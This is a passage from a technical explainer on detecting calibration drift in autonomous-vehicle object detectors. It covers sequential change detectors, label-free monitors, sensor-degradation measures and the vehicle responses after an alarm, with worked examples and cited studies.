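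The weights w_t allow for a change that could start at any time. The gambler splits the initial unit into portions of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1, and starts betting one portion at each step. A portion first bet just after a change hasn't lost anything in earlier bets. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) reports that the same kind of alarm, used in robotics with a threshold of 100, gave false alarms in fewer than 1% of runs and took 21.8 steps on average to detect a changed camera angle.

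Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 outcomes before a change and 2,500 after it. A neural network predicted a number with error bars. The table compares PITMonitor's average delay in detecting the change with that of ADWIN, an earlier detector that compares the older and newer parts of an adjustable window.

| Change | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 outcomes | 27 outcomes |
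| Gradual, over 500 outcomes | 189 | 27 |
| Local, spreading in three stages | 1,919 | 115 |

PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams, within its 5% cap, and detected the change in the other 96.2%. ADWIN did better on every measure, with false alarms in 0.9% of the streams and shorter delays. But ADWIN's false-alarm limit applies to each window and not to the whole stream, so the 0.9% might not hold over a longer run. PITMonitor's cap covers the whole stream, and this guarantee makes it considerably slower to detect a change.

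The slow alarms under local drift matter most for driving, where a change often affects only some inputs, such as pedestrians in the dark. The unaffected predictions dilute the signal, and PITMonitor needed most of the 2,500 outcomes to raise an alarm. Splitting the stream by condition would help if the split happens to isolate the affected inputs.

Farran's comparison also shows how much the false alarm rate depends on the alarm limit. The Page–Hinkley test, which Franck and colleagues describe as mathematically equivalent to a CUSUM chart, raised false alarms on 99.6% of the streams when run at its software library's default settings, with a limit that had not been fitted to the data.

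### Miscalibrated from the start

PITMonitor only compares new PIT values with old ones, so it misses an error that was there from the start. It can also raise an alarm when calibration improves, although the histogram of PIT values afterwards shows the direction of the change.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) instead tests whether the PIT values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The method fits a flexible curve to the earlier values and multiplies the evidence by the curve's height at the new value. If the error bars are too narrow, the curve rises at both ends, and the evidence grows even if they have been too narrow since the first day. Franck and colleagues' chart also compares outcomes with the stated scores, and its sum climbed from the start when they ran it on their network's uncorrected scores.

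However, no recalibrated detector is perfectly calibrated, and a test of perfect calibration will eventually detect a one-point error that makes no difference to driving, so it is better to test against a tolerance. Suppose the engineer accepts a detector if at least 75% of the boxes it scores at 0.8 are correct. The payoff can then be 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 for a correct box and 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 for a wrong one. The average payoff is at most 1 whenever the true share of correct boxes is 75% or more, so the cap on false alarms holds for the whole tolerated range.

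In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) use a tolerance to monitor a basketball team's margin of victory or defeat. They count an average margin of −1 point or worse as no change and look for an average above +1. Their guarantee on the average run length requires only that the margins be bounded; they need not be independent or identically distributed.

### How far a car drives before the alarm

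Suppose the share of correct detections among those scored 0.8 falls to 60%, and the car learns the outcomes of two such detections a second while driving at 90 km/h. The evidence starts at 1 when the change occurs. Each correct detection multiplies it by 0.75 and each wrong one by 2, so its natural logarithm rises by 0.105 per outcome on average. An alarm at α = 0.001 requires the evidence to reach 1,000, whose logarithm is 6.9. That takes about 6.9/0.105 = 66 outcomes, or 33 seconds, during which the car travels 825 metres.

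The size of the change has a large effect. The table assumes that the payoffs match the new share correct.

| New share correct at 0.8 | Outcomes | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 936 | 7.8 minutes | 11.7 km |
| 70% | 245 | 2.0 minutes | 3.1 km |
| 60% | 66 | 33 seconds | 825 m |
| 40% | 18 | 9 seconds | 225 m |

These delays are averages, and for the fall to 60% the standard deviation is about 37 outcomes, so a delay of 100 would not be unusual. The payoffs also have to suit the size of the change. If they are set for a fall to 60% but the share falls only to 75%, the evidence shrinks and the monitor would probably never raise an alarm. Splitting the initial unit among several payoffs, one for each size of change, fixes this but makes alarms slightly slower.

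The figure of 66 outcomes also assumes that the monitor starts just as the calibration changes. If it started an hour earlier, the same bet would lose 0.09 per outcome over the 7,200 outcomes before the change, and then need more than 50 minutes to win that back. A CUSUM chart avoids this problem with its floor at zero, and PITMonitor avoids it with its portions. But both need more evidence for an alarm as a result, as the next table shows for the fall from 80% to 60%. The last row combines the example's payoffs with PITMonitor's weights.

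| Method | Outcomes | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| One bet that starts at the change, α = 0.001 | 66 | 825 m |
| CUSUM, at most one false alarm per 1,000 hours on average | 151 | 1.9 km |
| Portions entering at every step, α = 0.001, change after 100 hours | 324 | 4.0 km |

The CUSUM row uses a result from Shin and colleagues that raising an alarm when the evidence reaches a given level gives an average run length of at least that level. A thousand hours contain 7.2 million outcomes, so an alarm level of 7.2 million, whose natural logarithm is 15.8, gives an average run length of at least a thousand hours. In the last row, the portion that enters after 100 hours is tiny, so it has to grow much more to raise an alarm.

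Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that if a monitor caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm, its delay in detecting a change must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the stable period before it. Their method uses weights that shrink more slowly than PITMonitor's, and its delay comes close to that limit.

PITMonitor can also miss a change that comes after a long stable period. Its bin counts reflect that period and adapt slowly, while the new PIT values enter the ranking and soon look normal, so the signal can fade before the evidence reaches the threshold. Liu and colleagues avoid the fading by comparing every new value with a fixed reference set. Their detection delay hardly depended on when the change came, and after 4,000 to 8,000 stable observations it was two to five times shorter than with earlier methods.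 They monitored scores computed from the inputs, but a fixed set of PIT values from the release tests could serve the same purpose.

These delays are short enough to detect lasting changes. A worn lens might lower the share correct by 5 percentage points over several months. A CUSUM chart tuned to that loss, with the same limit of one false alarm per 1,000 hours, would need about 2,100 outcomes, or 18 minutes of driving. The effects of a faulty software update or the first weeks of a new season would also last long enough to detect. Slow drift also occurs in medicine. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of models that predict kidney injury, in which calibration worsened over nine years although the models still ranked patients as well as before.

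But an alarm based on outcomes is too slow for sudden glare. Even if every box with a score of 0.8 were wrong and the payoffs were ideal for that case, an alarm at α = 0.001 would take five outcomes, or 2.5 seconds, in which the car would travel about 60 metres. If the outcomes come from tracking in hindsight, each one arrives several seconds later. By then the car may have left the glare or hit something. Better statistics can't remove this delay, so protection against brief hazards has to come from signals that don't need outcomes.

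### Repeated frames and related mistakes

The calculation above counts each object once. If a monitor counted every frame instead, a false box that had a score of 0.8 and persisted for ten frames would double the evidence ten times, to 1,024. That single mistake would raise an alarm that should have had a probability of one in a thousand. A calibrated detector gets one in five boxes with this score wrong, so the first false alarm would come almost at once.

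Control charts have the same weakness. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (Nguyen, Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues, 2021) warns that correlation between successive observations raises the false-alarm rate unless the chart accounts for it. The usual remedy is to predict each observation from the previous ones and chart the prediction error, as *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) does. For detections, it is simpler to pick one frame per object before knowing whether the box was right.

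Mistakes on different objects can still be related, for instance when the same patch of spray hides two cars. Arnold and colleagues have a solution for cases where the relation lasts no longer than the wait for an outcome. Suppose outcomes arrive four seconds late, so that eight predictions are pending at any time. The monitor splits the outcomes into eight sequences, each containing every eighth outcome, and averages their evidence. It also raises the alarm threshold by a factor of about 5.7 (e × ln 8, where e ≈ 2.718). *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives the same factor for overlapping weather forecasts.

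This slows the alarm, because each sequence grows at an eighth of the speed. The delay in the main example rises from 66 outcomes to about 660, or 8 kilometres. A team might reasonably prefer to ignore weak relations between objects and check the false-alarm rate on recorded drives.

### Ordinary weather that looks like drift

Relations that last longer usually come from the weather or the light. The detector from the opening example was right on 83% of the boxes it scored 0.8 by day, and on 53% at night. With the payoffs for a fall to 60%, a single monitor would raise an alarm after about 40 outcomes in the dark, which is 20 seconds into every night drive. The scores would be too high, but the detector itself would not have changed.

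PITMonitor would also have trouble here, because its guarantee assumes that the PIT values before a change are independent and come from one distribution. The best remedy is to correct the scores for each condition and then monitor the corrected scores. An alarm at night then means the night correction no longer fits. If the outcomes are proxies, it could also mean the proxies have got worse.

A CUSUM chart can also keep signalling after a shower has passed, because its sum takes time to fall. In an example from *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012), a process was faulty from step 20 to step 60, and a chart without an upper bound signalled from step 33 to step 86. Capping the sum lets the chart recover sooner, which would suit a car that only needs to know whether its scores are reliable at the moment. The cap has to be above the alarm limit.

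The monitor could also separate different kinds of change. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, does this for models that predict which borrowers will repay a mortgage early. More borrowers repay early when interest rates fall, but the model may still rank them correctly. Xu therefore takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only how well the model identified which loans were repaid.

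The same idea works for two boxes with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, of which exactly one turns out to be real. The odds are 9 and 1.5, so the first box should be the real one with probability 9/(9 + 1.5) = 86%. If pedestrians become rarer, both odds shrink by the same factor and the probability stays at 86%. If blur makes the scores need a temperature of 2, the odds become 3 and 1.22, and the probability falls to 71%. A test based on such comparisons would detect a dirty lens but not a move from a city to a rural road.

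On US mortgage data from 2016 to 2025, Xu's monitor of the overall level raised an alarm for both models, but a test for a fall in the slope (1/T in the notation used here) did not. A more sensitive rule detected a change in each model's slope. A vehicle would need both kinds of monitor, because overconfident scores impair planning whatever their cause.

In an aircraft-taxiing simulator, *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) also used two measures of evidence together to tell a degraded sensor from a new environment. The method made no mistakes in the reported trials, although simulated cases are cleaner than those on a road.

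### Dividing the false-alarm budget

Running one monitor per condition creates many chances of a false alarm. If 24 monitors share a total false-alarm probability of 0.001, each gets 0.001/24 and must reach evidence of 24,000 instead of 1,000 to raise an alarm. Because evidence multiplies from one outcome to the next, the delay in the main example rises only from 66 outcomes to 96. The calculation doesn't require the monitors to be independent.

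Several alarms at once can make each more credible. Dandapanthula and Ramdas use a rule that lowers the threshold when many monitors have strong evidence. If four of the 24 do, the threshold for each falls to 6,000, a quarter of what it would be for one alone. The rule limits the expected share of false alarms among those reported, which suits a team that investigates alarms in batches.

For monitors with an average run length, Dandapanthula and Ramdas relate the false alarm budget to the time spent monitoring. A team might accept one false alarm a month across all 24 monitors. If a month has 30 hours of driving, or 216,000 outcomes, each monitor's evidence must reach 24 × 216,000, or about 5.2 million, before it raises an alarm. The delay is then about 148 outcomes.

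Lack of data is a much bigger obstacle than the divided budget. Suppose a car drives for an hour a day, rain at night makes up 0.5% of that time, and the car confirms or refutes one pedestrian detection every ten minutes in that condition. That gives 11 outcomes a year, so 66 would take six years. By then the car will have had new software and perhaps a new windscreen, so a single car can't monitor its own calibration in a condition this rare.

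A fleet of a thousand such cars would collect 66 outcomes in a little over two days, fast enough to catch a faulty update that affects them all. But pooling hides faults in single cars. If one car's share correct falls from 80% to 60%, the pooled share falls by only 0.02 percentage points. Each car therefore needs its own monitor, at least for common conditions. If the operator wants a false-alarm probability of 0.001 for the whole fleet, each car's evidence must reach a million before it triggers an alarm, which takes 132 outcomes in the main example.

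The pooled outcomes also have to come from different situations. If all 66 come from one city on one wet evening, the cars drove through the same storm and may have made the same mistakes, so the outcomes provide more evidence about that storm than about the detectors. Using at most one outcome per car per evening doesn't solve this. The operator should also limit how much any one storm can add to the evidence, even though this delays the alarm until it rains somewhere else.

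## Monitoring when no outcomes are available

A vehicle sometimes needs a warning before any outcome is available, for instance when it drives into glare or ice forms on its camera. It then has only its images and the detector's boxes and scores. A monitor that uses only these can respond within a frame or two, but it can't observe whether the scores are right. It has to infer this from an assumption about how errors arise, and methods differ mainly in this assumption.

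### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose a pedestrian detector gives every box a score of either 0.8 or 0.2. In the city where engineers tested it, half of the boxes scored 0.8 and half scored 0.2, and both scores were calibrated. On a new road, only 32% of the boxes score 0.8. This change has at least two possible explanations.

A new road may offer fewer clear views, while a box that looks a certain way is still as likely to contain a pedestrian. Statisticians call this covariate shift. In that case, 80% of the boxes that score 0.8 are still correct.

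Alternatively, pedestrians may simply be rarer, as in the earlier example of the rural road. This is label shift. In the city, 80% of the real pedestrians and 20% of the false boxes scored 0.8. If a share π of the boxes on the new road are pedestrians, then

0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.32,

so π = 0.20. The share correct among boxes that score 0.8 is then 0.8 × 0.20 / 0.32 = 50%.

The images and scores are the same under both explanations, so any monitor that relies on them alone must produce the same estimate in either case. If it estimates 80%, it could be 30 points too high. The safest single estimate, 65%, is wrong by 15 points either way, and collecting more images wouldn't help.

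Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this limit is general. Even unlimited labelled data from the old setting and unlimited unlabelled data from the new one aren't enough to work out a model's accuracy in the new setting without further assumptions that fix how probable each label is for each image. So no single method can work for every kind of shift. The proof concerns accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to calibration, which also depends on the unknown share of correct predictions.

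### Three alarms that are easy to confuse

Teams often use changes in the inputs as a proxy for lost accuracy, as Naveed and colleagues describe. But an alarm could mean that the input is unusual, that accuracy has fallen, or that the scores are miscalibrated, and each of these can happen without the other two.

A model's input can change with little loss of accuracy. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. The records changed in later years, but the model predicted almost as well as before. Calibration can also stay the same when the input changes. If a new lens tints every image slightly green, a detector that relies on shape may still produce the same boxes and scores.

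Accuracy can fall even when every image resembles the training data and the scores stay calibrated. Suppose a detector correctly gives near cars a score of 0.9 and distant cars 0.6. In a town with equal numbers of each, 75% of its boxes are correct, but on a motorway where 80% of the cars are distant, the share falls to 66%.

A faulty software update can cause miscalibration without changing the images or the detector's accuracy, so a monitor that checks only the images would miss it. If the update loads a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.94, but boxes with that score are still correct only 80% of the time. The order of the boxes by score stays the same, and no score crosses 0.5, so a threshold at 0.5 keeps the same boxes.

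### Average and thresholded confidence

The average score is the estimate of accuracy that takes the least computation, at one addition per box. If 1,000 boxes have an average score of 0.78, the estimate is that 780 are correct. This assumes that the scores are calibrated, so it can't be used to check their calibration. After the faulty update, for example, the average score would rise and the monitor would report that the detector had improved.

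A drop in the average score can still be a useful sign of trouble, but it may understate the problem, as the earlier estimate for DETR at night suggests.

Garg and colleagues proposed a method that depends less on the scale of the scores, called average thresholded confidence:

1. On labelled data, find the threshold that as many predictions exceed as are correct. If 830 of 1,000 boxes are correct and 830 score above 0.62, the threshold is 0.62.
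2. In service, count the share of predictions above this threshold. If 600 of 1,000 boxes score above 0.62 at night, the estimated accuracy is 60%.

The estimate is right if there are as many correct boxes below the threshold as wrong ones above it. The threshold was chosen to make this true of the labelled data, but it may not stay true. Suppose that on a wet evening the detector outputs 50 extra boxes on reflections of tail lights, all with scores above 0.62. The estimate would rise from 83% to 84%, while the true share of correct boxes would fall to 79%.

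Garg and colleagues tested both estimates on image classifiers after correcting the classifiers' scores with a temperature fitted on familiar data. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test images | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs with artificial damage | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Animals of the same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 4.0 |
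| Animals of new kinds within the same classes | 26.1 | 14.5 |

Thresholding helps, but an error of 14.5 points is too large for a safety monitor. Unfamiliar types of a known class, such as a foreign model of lorry or an unusual wheelchair, are also common on the road. These tests used classifiers that label whole images. For a detector, both estimates would leave out the objects it missed.

Thresholded confidence can also give a rough check of calibration if engineers compare the accuracy it estimates with the detector's average score. If the estimated accuracy is 60% and the average score is 0.78, the detector may be overconfident by 18 points. Such a gap is a reason to collect outcomes, because the accuracy estimate depends on an assumption that may not hold. For a detector with one score per box, changing the temperature doesn't change the accuracy estimate as long as engineers also refit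 the threshold.

### Disagreement between models

A monitor can also run two networks on the same images and treat their disagreement as a sign of error. Suppose both answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong on a share e of the images, and both are wrong on a share b. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements is

2(e − b).

This equals the error rate e only if b is half of e, that is, if the networks share half of their mistakes. If both networks are wrong on 10% of clear images and share half of those mistakes, they disagree on 10%, which matches the error rate. If fog raises the error rate to 30% and the shared fraction of mistakes to four-fifths, they disagree on only 12%, so the monitor would show a small problem when the error rate had tripled.

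Garg and colleagues tested a version with two networks that differed only in the randomness of their training. Its estimates were off by an average of 6.3 points on the damaged photographs and 23.5 on the new kinds of animals, only slightly less than estimates based on average confidence. Running a second full network also roughly doubles the computation.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid most of this cost in their method, D3M, by varying only the last layer of one network. During training, the network learns a spread for each of its logits as well as a value, so software can draw alternative predictions without running the whole network again. The monitor then works as follows:

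1. Take a batch of familiar images that the network did not train on, and draw many alternative sets of predictions for it.
2. Count how often each set differs from the network's main predictions, and keep the highest rate. Repeat this for many batches to find the normal range.
3. In service, compute the same rate for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it exceeds all but a share α of the normal rates.

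The assumption is that shifts that harm accuracy also make the alternative predictions disagree more. With α = 10% and batches of 50, D3M detected the loss of accuracy in 99% of tests on tissue images from other hospitals. The rate was 74% on a newly collected set of small photographs and 69% on data from heart patients, where the standard deviation between training runs was 33 percentage points. D3M raised few false alarms on the hospital records that changed without harming accuracy.

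D3M suits a vehicle because it needs no training data in service, but none of these tests involved driving. The false-alarm rate would also need to be much lower. A camera that records 30 frames a second fills 2,160 batches of 50 in an hour, so α = 10% would give about 216 false alarms in that time. The range measured on random batches also might not apply to consecutive frames.

The closest test for driving comes from NIST, the US standards institute. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors in a simulated car that approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. They set any score below 0.20 to zero and recorded the average and spread of the five scores. For a comfortable stop, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign. Fog and a low sun had the largest effects of the weather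 settings, and the spread was wide in the worst combinations.

However, the spread can be small when the danger is greatest. In one clear-weather run, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The average was still close to zero at 25.55 metres, so all five scores must have been close to zero. The scores differed widely only after the car had passed the point where it should have begun to stop. In another clear-weather run, the sign had an altered colour, contrast and texture. Between about 35 and 32 metres, the average fell from 0.65 to 0.15 and the spread narrowed, because the detectors all indicated that there was probably no sign.

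All five detectors were trained on the same collection of photographs, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Agreement among them is therefore weak evidence of safety, although disagreement is still a reason for caution. Running five detectors also takes several times the computing power of running one, and few vehicles have that much to spare.

### Distance from the training data

A distance monitor compares the network's features for a new image with those for training images and raises an alarm if even the nearest training features are far away. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes a related approach that stores the patterns of active neurons from training and flags any pattern that did not occur there.

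Both approaches detect unusual inputs and rely on the assumption that such inputs cause errors. The green tint is a counterexample. Errors can also increase without the distance changing much. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, a distance test raised an alarm in only 3% to 5% of trials on the newly collected photographs, even though accuracy had fallen. That is below the 10% false-alarm rate the test allowed on unchanged data.

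*TRIM*, published in October 2026, tests a distance monitor for a lidar detector on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 short drives with labelled objects. The monitor had to identify bad frames, in which the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen bad frame above a randomly chosen good one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Using the average distance to the 50 nearest good training frames, the monitor scored 0.617, only slightly better than chance.

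The memory and computation needed depend on how many training frames the vehicle stores. *TRIM* used about 19,500 good frames with 3,200 numbers each, or about 62 million numbers. At four bytes each, they take up 250 megabytes, and a plain search reads all of them for every new frame. Storing only a representative sample would reduce both memory and computation.

### Networks that predict a detector's errors

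Engineers can train a second, smaller network to learn which of the detector's internal features go with errors, rather than assuming that unusual features mean errors. They run the detector on labelled drives, mark the frames where it did badly, and train the small network to recognise those frames from the features. The small network needs no labels in service, but the method relies on the link between features and errors being the same on new roads and in new weather.

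Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, did this for a camera detector. They took the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the last feature-extraction layer, and trained a classifier on these values to predict whether average precision in the frame was below a threshold. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, combine features from four layers to predict whether the detector has missed any object. *TRIM* tracks the features over several frames. The table compares the AUROC of these monitors with that of monitors based on the detector's confidence scores. Where the table gives a range, it covers two detectors. Each monitor was tested on the same dataset it was trained on.

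| Study | Driving data | Confidence scores | Internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | KITTI | 0.32–0.36 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Rahman and colleagues | BDD100K | 0.65–0.67 | 0.80–0.82 |
| Keser and Knoll | KITTI | 0.74–0.85 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Keser and Knoll | BDD100K | 0.70–0.80 | 0.72–0.80 |
| *TRIM* | nuScenes | 0.44 | 0.70 |

A value below 0.5 means that confidence tended to be higher in the bad frames. According to *TRIM*, this is probably because frames with a missed object also tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest score in the frame. Keser and Knoll trained a classifier on the scores instead of using them directly. On BDD100K, which is more varied than the German street images in KITTI, their internal features then added only 0.01 to 0.02. A trained classifier on the scores is therefore worth trying before a more complex method.

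False alarms are the main obstacle. When set to catch 80% of the frames with a missed road user, *TRIM*'s best monitor also flags 50% of the good frames. Since 15% of the test frames were bad, it would raise an alarm in more than half of all frames, and only about 22% of the alarms would be right. When set to catch 95%, it flags 76% of the good frames. Following the features over time raised AUROC only slightly, from 0.686 for single frames to 0.704.

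Results on unfamiliar data are mixed. When Rahman and colleagues trained both the detector and the monitor on KITTI and tested them on BDD100K, AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.86. When they trained on BDD100K and tested on KITTI, it fell to 0.59 for one detector and 0.70 for the other. A later paper by the same team, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020), reports AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on datasets that neither the detector nor the monitor had trained on. Its monitor predicts average precision over ten frames instead of one, which removes much of the frame-to-frame noise.

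That result would be very good, but some of the published figures are inconsistent. In one test, the monitor caught 95% of the bad windows while flagging 6.4% of the good ones. On an ordinary ROC curve, those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.936 × 0.95 = 0.89, but the paper reports 0.873. The discrepancy may come from how the paper converts five performance levels into a yes-or-no alarm. It is a reason to repeat the test before relying on the result.

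These monitors take little computing time. The ten-frame monitor took 3.3 milliseconds on a workstation, compared with 28 milliseconds for the detector. *TRIM*'s final step took 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and Keser and Knoll's network also runs in under a millisecond.

Both 2026 comparisons, *TRIM* and the one by Keser and Knoll, use real driving data, but they test for missed objects, not miscalibration. They also leave out thresholded confidence and disagreement between models. No one seems to have tested all these methods on the same drives with calibration as the target. Engineers could train an error-predicting network to predict miscalibration instead, using the gap between the average score and the share of correct boxes over a few hundred boxes as its target, but it would need far more labelled drives.

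### Fog, blur and blocked lenses

Software can also measure a known cause of errors directly. Fog density follows from the contrast of lane markings at two distances, as described earlier. For glare, it can count the pixels at maximum brightness. For blur, a common method compares each pixel with its four neighbours:

L = 4 × (brightness of the pixel) − (sum of its neighbours' brightness).

Sharp edges give large positive and negative values of L, and blur brings these values closer to zero, so a fall in the variance of L over the image suggests a loss of focus. The variance also rises with noise and falls when the camera faces a blank wall, so it is better to compare images of similar scenes and light, or to use only the edges of lane markings and signs.

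A blocked patch of lens is easiest to find while the vehicle is moving. Road, buildings and sky pass across most of the image, so the brightness of a clean patch varies. If a patch's brightness stays constant to within the sensor's noise for ten seconds of driving in town, something is probably covering that part of the lens. The software has to ignore the car's bonnet and allow for clear sky or an unlit road at night.

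These measures need only a few operations per pixel, far fewer than a detector. They also identify a cause that someone can act on, such as a dirty lens. But they detect only the problems that engineers thought of, and they don't show how much a problem affects the scores. Engineers therefore need labelled drives at several levels of fog, blur or dirt to convert a measure of visibility into an expected calibration error. The resulting table is valid only for the detector and camera used to make it.

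### Pairing a fast signal with outcomes

A fast signal can be enough when the response is simple and easy to reverse, such as washing the lens. A slower monitor that uses outcomes should be used as well when the response is disruptive, such as withdrawing a vehicle from night driving, or when the fast signal's assumption may no longer hold. That assumption should be rechecked after a change of software, season or city. The slower monitor is also needed to detect faults that leave the images unchanged, such as the wrong temperature file.

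The two monitors work best when engineers also use the fast signal to group the outcomes. Suppose it flags 10% of frames, and among boxes that score 0.8, 60% are correct in flagged frames and 82% in the others. The pooled share is still about 80%, so only a separate monitor for flagged frames would find the error. At two outcomes a second across all frames, that monitor would take about five and a half minutes to collect the 66 outcomes that the simplest test needs to detect a fall from 80% to 60%. Engineers can then fit a separate temperature for flagged frames, much as they would for rain or night.

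If the fast signal keeps raising alarms but the confidence scores in the flagged frames match the outcomes, the signal's alarm threshold is too low for that setting. Engineers should raise the threshold only after collecting enough outcomes in the same condition, because a signal that raises false alarms in a new city may still detect real calibration errors in fog.

Fleet operators can also use the fast signal to choose which recordings people label, since a random sample contains few unusual frames. The sample also needs unflagged frames, because flagged frames alone would make the detector look worse than it is and couldn't show how often the signal misses errors. If the signal flags 10% of frames and people label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged frames, any estimate for the whole fleet should weight each flagged frame by 0.2 and each unflagged frame by 1.8.

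## What the vehicle or robot does after an alarm

An alarm makes a vehicle safer only if it changes how the vehicle drives. Engineers therefore choose the responses before release, and it makes sense to begin with those that act fastest and disrupt driving least. The times below are rough estimates for a car at 90 km/h.

| Response | Time to take effect | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
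| Switch correction or widen error bars | One frame | Larger safety margins, more false boxes |
| Rely more on another sensor | One frame | Less use of a sensor that was working |
| Slow down | Seconds | Lost time, some risk from traffic behind |
| Hand over to a person | Several seconds | An interruption, and less trust in the next alert |
| Stop | About 6 seconds in the lane, minutes to reach a safe place | A blocked road, possibly a collision |
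| Recalibrate or retrain | Days to months | Labelling and testing |

### Changing the correction or the sensor weights

If the alarm comes from a condition with its own labelled drives, the car can load the correction for that condition. Otherwise it can widen its error bars by a factor measured in the worst condition tested, but wider error bars can stop it from passing obstacles it would otherwise pass. Suppose a car has 0.8 metres to spare as it passes a parked van, and the van's estimated position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The 90% interval extends 0.49 metres towards the car. With the factor of 1.8 from the earlier fog example, it extends 0.89 metres, which is more than the space available, so the car has to wait or cross the centre line.

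Lowering the scores can even make the car less cautious. The night correction from the earlier example turns a score of 0.80 into 0.53, which is too low for a tracker that starts new tracks only at 0.6 or above. Engineers should store each correction together with its thresholds, so that the car always loads both.

Relying more on another sensor works in a similar way. In the earlier fusion example, dividing the colour camera's logit by 2 lowers the combined score from 0.90 to 0.82. The change matters more when the camera misses someone. If the camera gives a pedestrian a score of only 0.10 and the radar gives 0.70, the combined score is 0.21 with the camera at full weight and 0.44 with its logit halved. With a detection threshold of 0.3, the system would miss the pedestrian in the first case and detect her in the second. This only works if the car has a second sensor that still works in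 the condition that caused the alarm.

### Slowing down to match the detection distance

A car should be able to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects objects. With speed v, reaction time r and braking deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = vr + v²/(2a).

At 90 km/h (25 metres per second), with a one-second reaction time and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 25 + 62.5 = 87.5 metres to stop. If it reliably detects objects only to 50 metres, it has to slow to about 64 km/h. On snow, where the brakes might manage only 2 m/s², the limit would be 44 km/h.

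Gentle braking at 2 m/s² from 90 to 64 km/h takes about 3.5 seconds and 76 metres, which is farther than the car can reliably see. The car should therefore begin to slow when visibility starts to fall, rather than wait for an alarm based on outcomes.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, propose a way to measure the detection distance. They drove a car with cameras towards a red saloon and a dummy pedestrian on a test track with artificial rain. For each image, they multiplied the detector's confidence score by the IoU of its box. They define the detection distance as the farthest distance at which this product exceeds a chosen threshold with a chosen probability, and they averaged it over many thresholds and probabilities. The table gives the averages for the saloon on a rainy night, with the speed each would allow under the assumptions above.

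| Detector | Average reliable distance | Speed that allows a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 3.8 m | 11 km/h |
| DyHead | 21.5 m | 38 km/h |
| YOLOX | 23.8 m | 40 km/h |
| Grounding DINO | 29.6 m | 46 km/h |
| GLIP | 37.3 m | 54 km/h |

These speeds aren't limits for real cars. The detectors had no extra training for the track, and averaging over strict and lenient thresholds gives a distance that no single vehicle would use. In one example, Jiang and colleagues define a 50-metre safety envelope with a probability of 0.5, so a detection at its edge could fall short in nearly half of the images, and emergency braking needs a higher probability.

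The measure also depends on calibration. Doubling a detector's scores would lengthen its reliable distance even though it found nothing new. Counting how often the detector finds the object at the vehicle's own threshold would be a safer way to set a speed limit.

Needless slowing seems to do limited harm on the evidence so far. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed that investigation on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. This suggests that engineers can accept more false alarms that slow the car than false alarms that stop it, though it doesn't justify a monitor that slows the car every few minutes.

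### Handing over and stopping

A handover works only if the person has time to understand the road. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, find the danger and act, a car at 90 km/h travels 125 metres in that time. If the car can detect obstacles only 50 metres ahead, it will reach a stationary obstacle two seconds after detecting it. The car therefore has to request a handover when visibility drops, before any particular obstacle appears. The driver may also see little in the same fog, so the car should slow down while it waits for the driver to take over. A remote operator watching the car's camera images has the same problem, plus a transmission delay.

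If nobody takes over, the car has to stop, and where it stops matters a great deal. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that were hit while stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. According to *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (OhMyGeek!, 2026), a lorry struck a Model 3 on Interstate 4 in Florida on 6 October 2025 and pushed it into another heavy vehicle. On 31 October, a pickup truck hit a Model 3 on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died.

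Tesla withheld its account of both crashes, so the public doesn't know why the cars stopped. The software may have braked when nothing was in the way, or the drivers may have fallen ill or asleep. The crashes therefore aren't evidence that a safety response failed, but they do show how dangerous it is to stop in a motorway lane.

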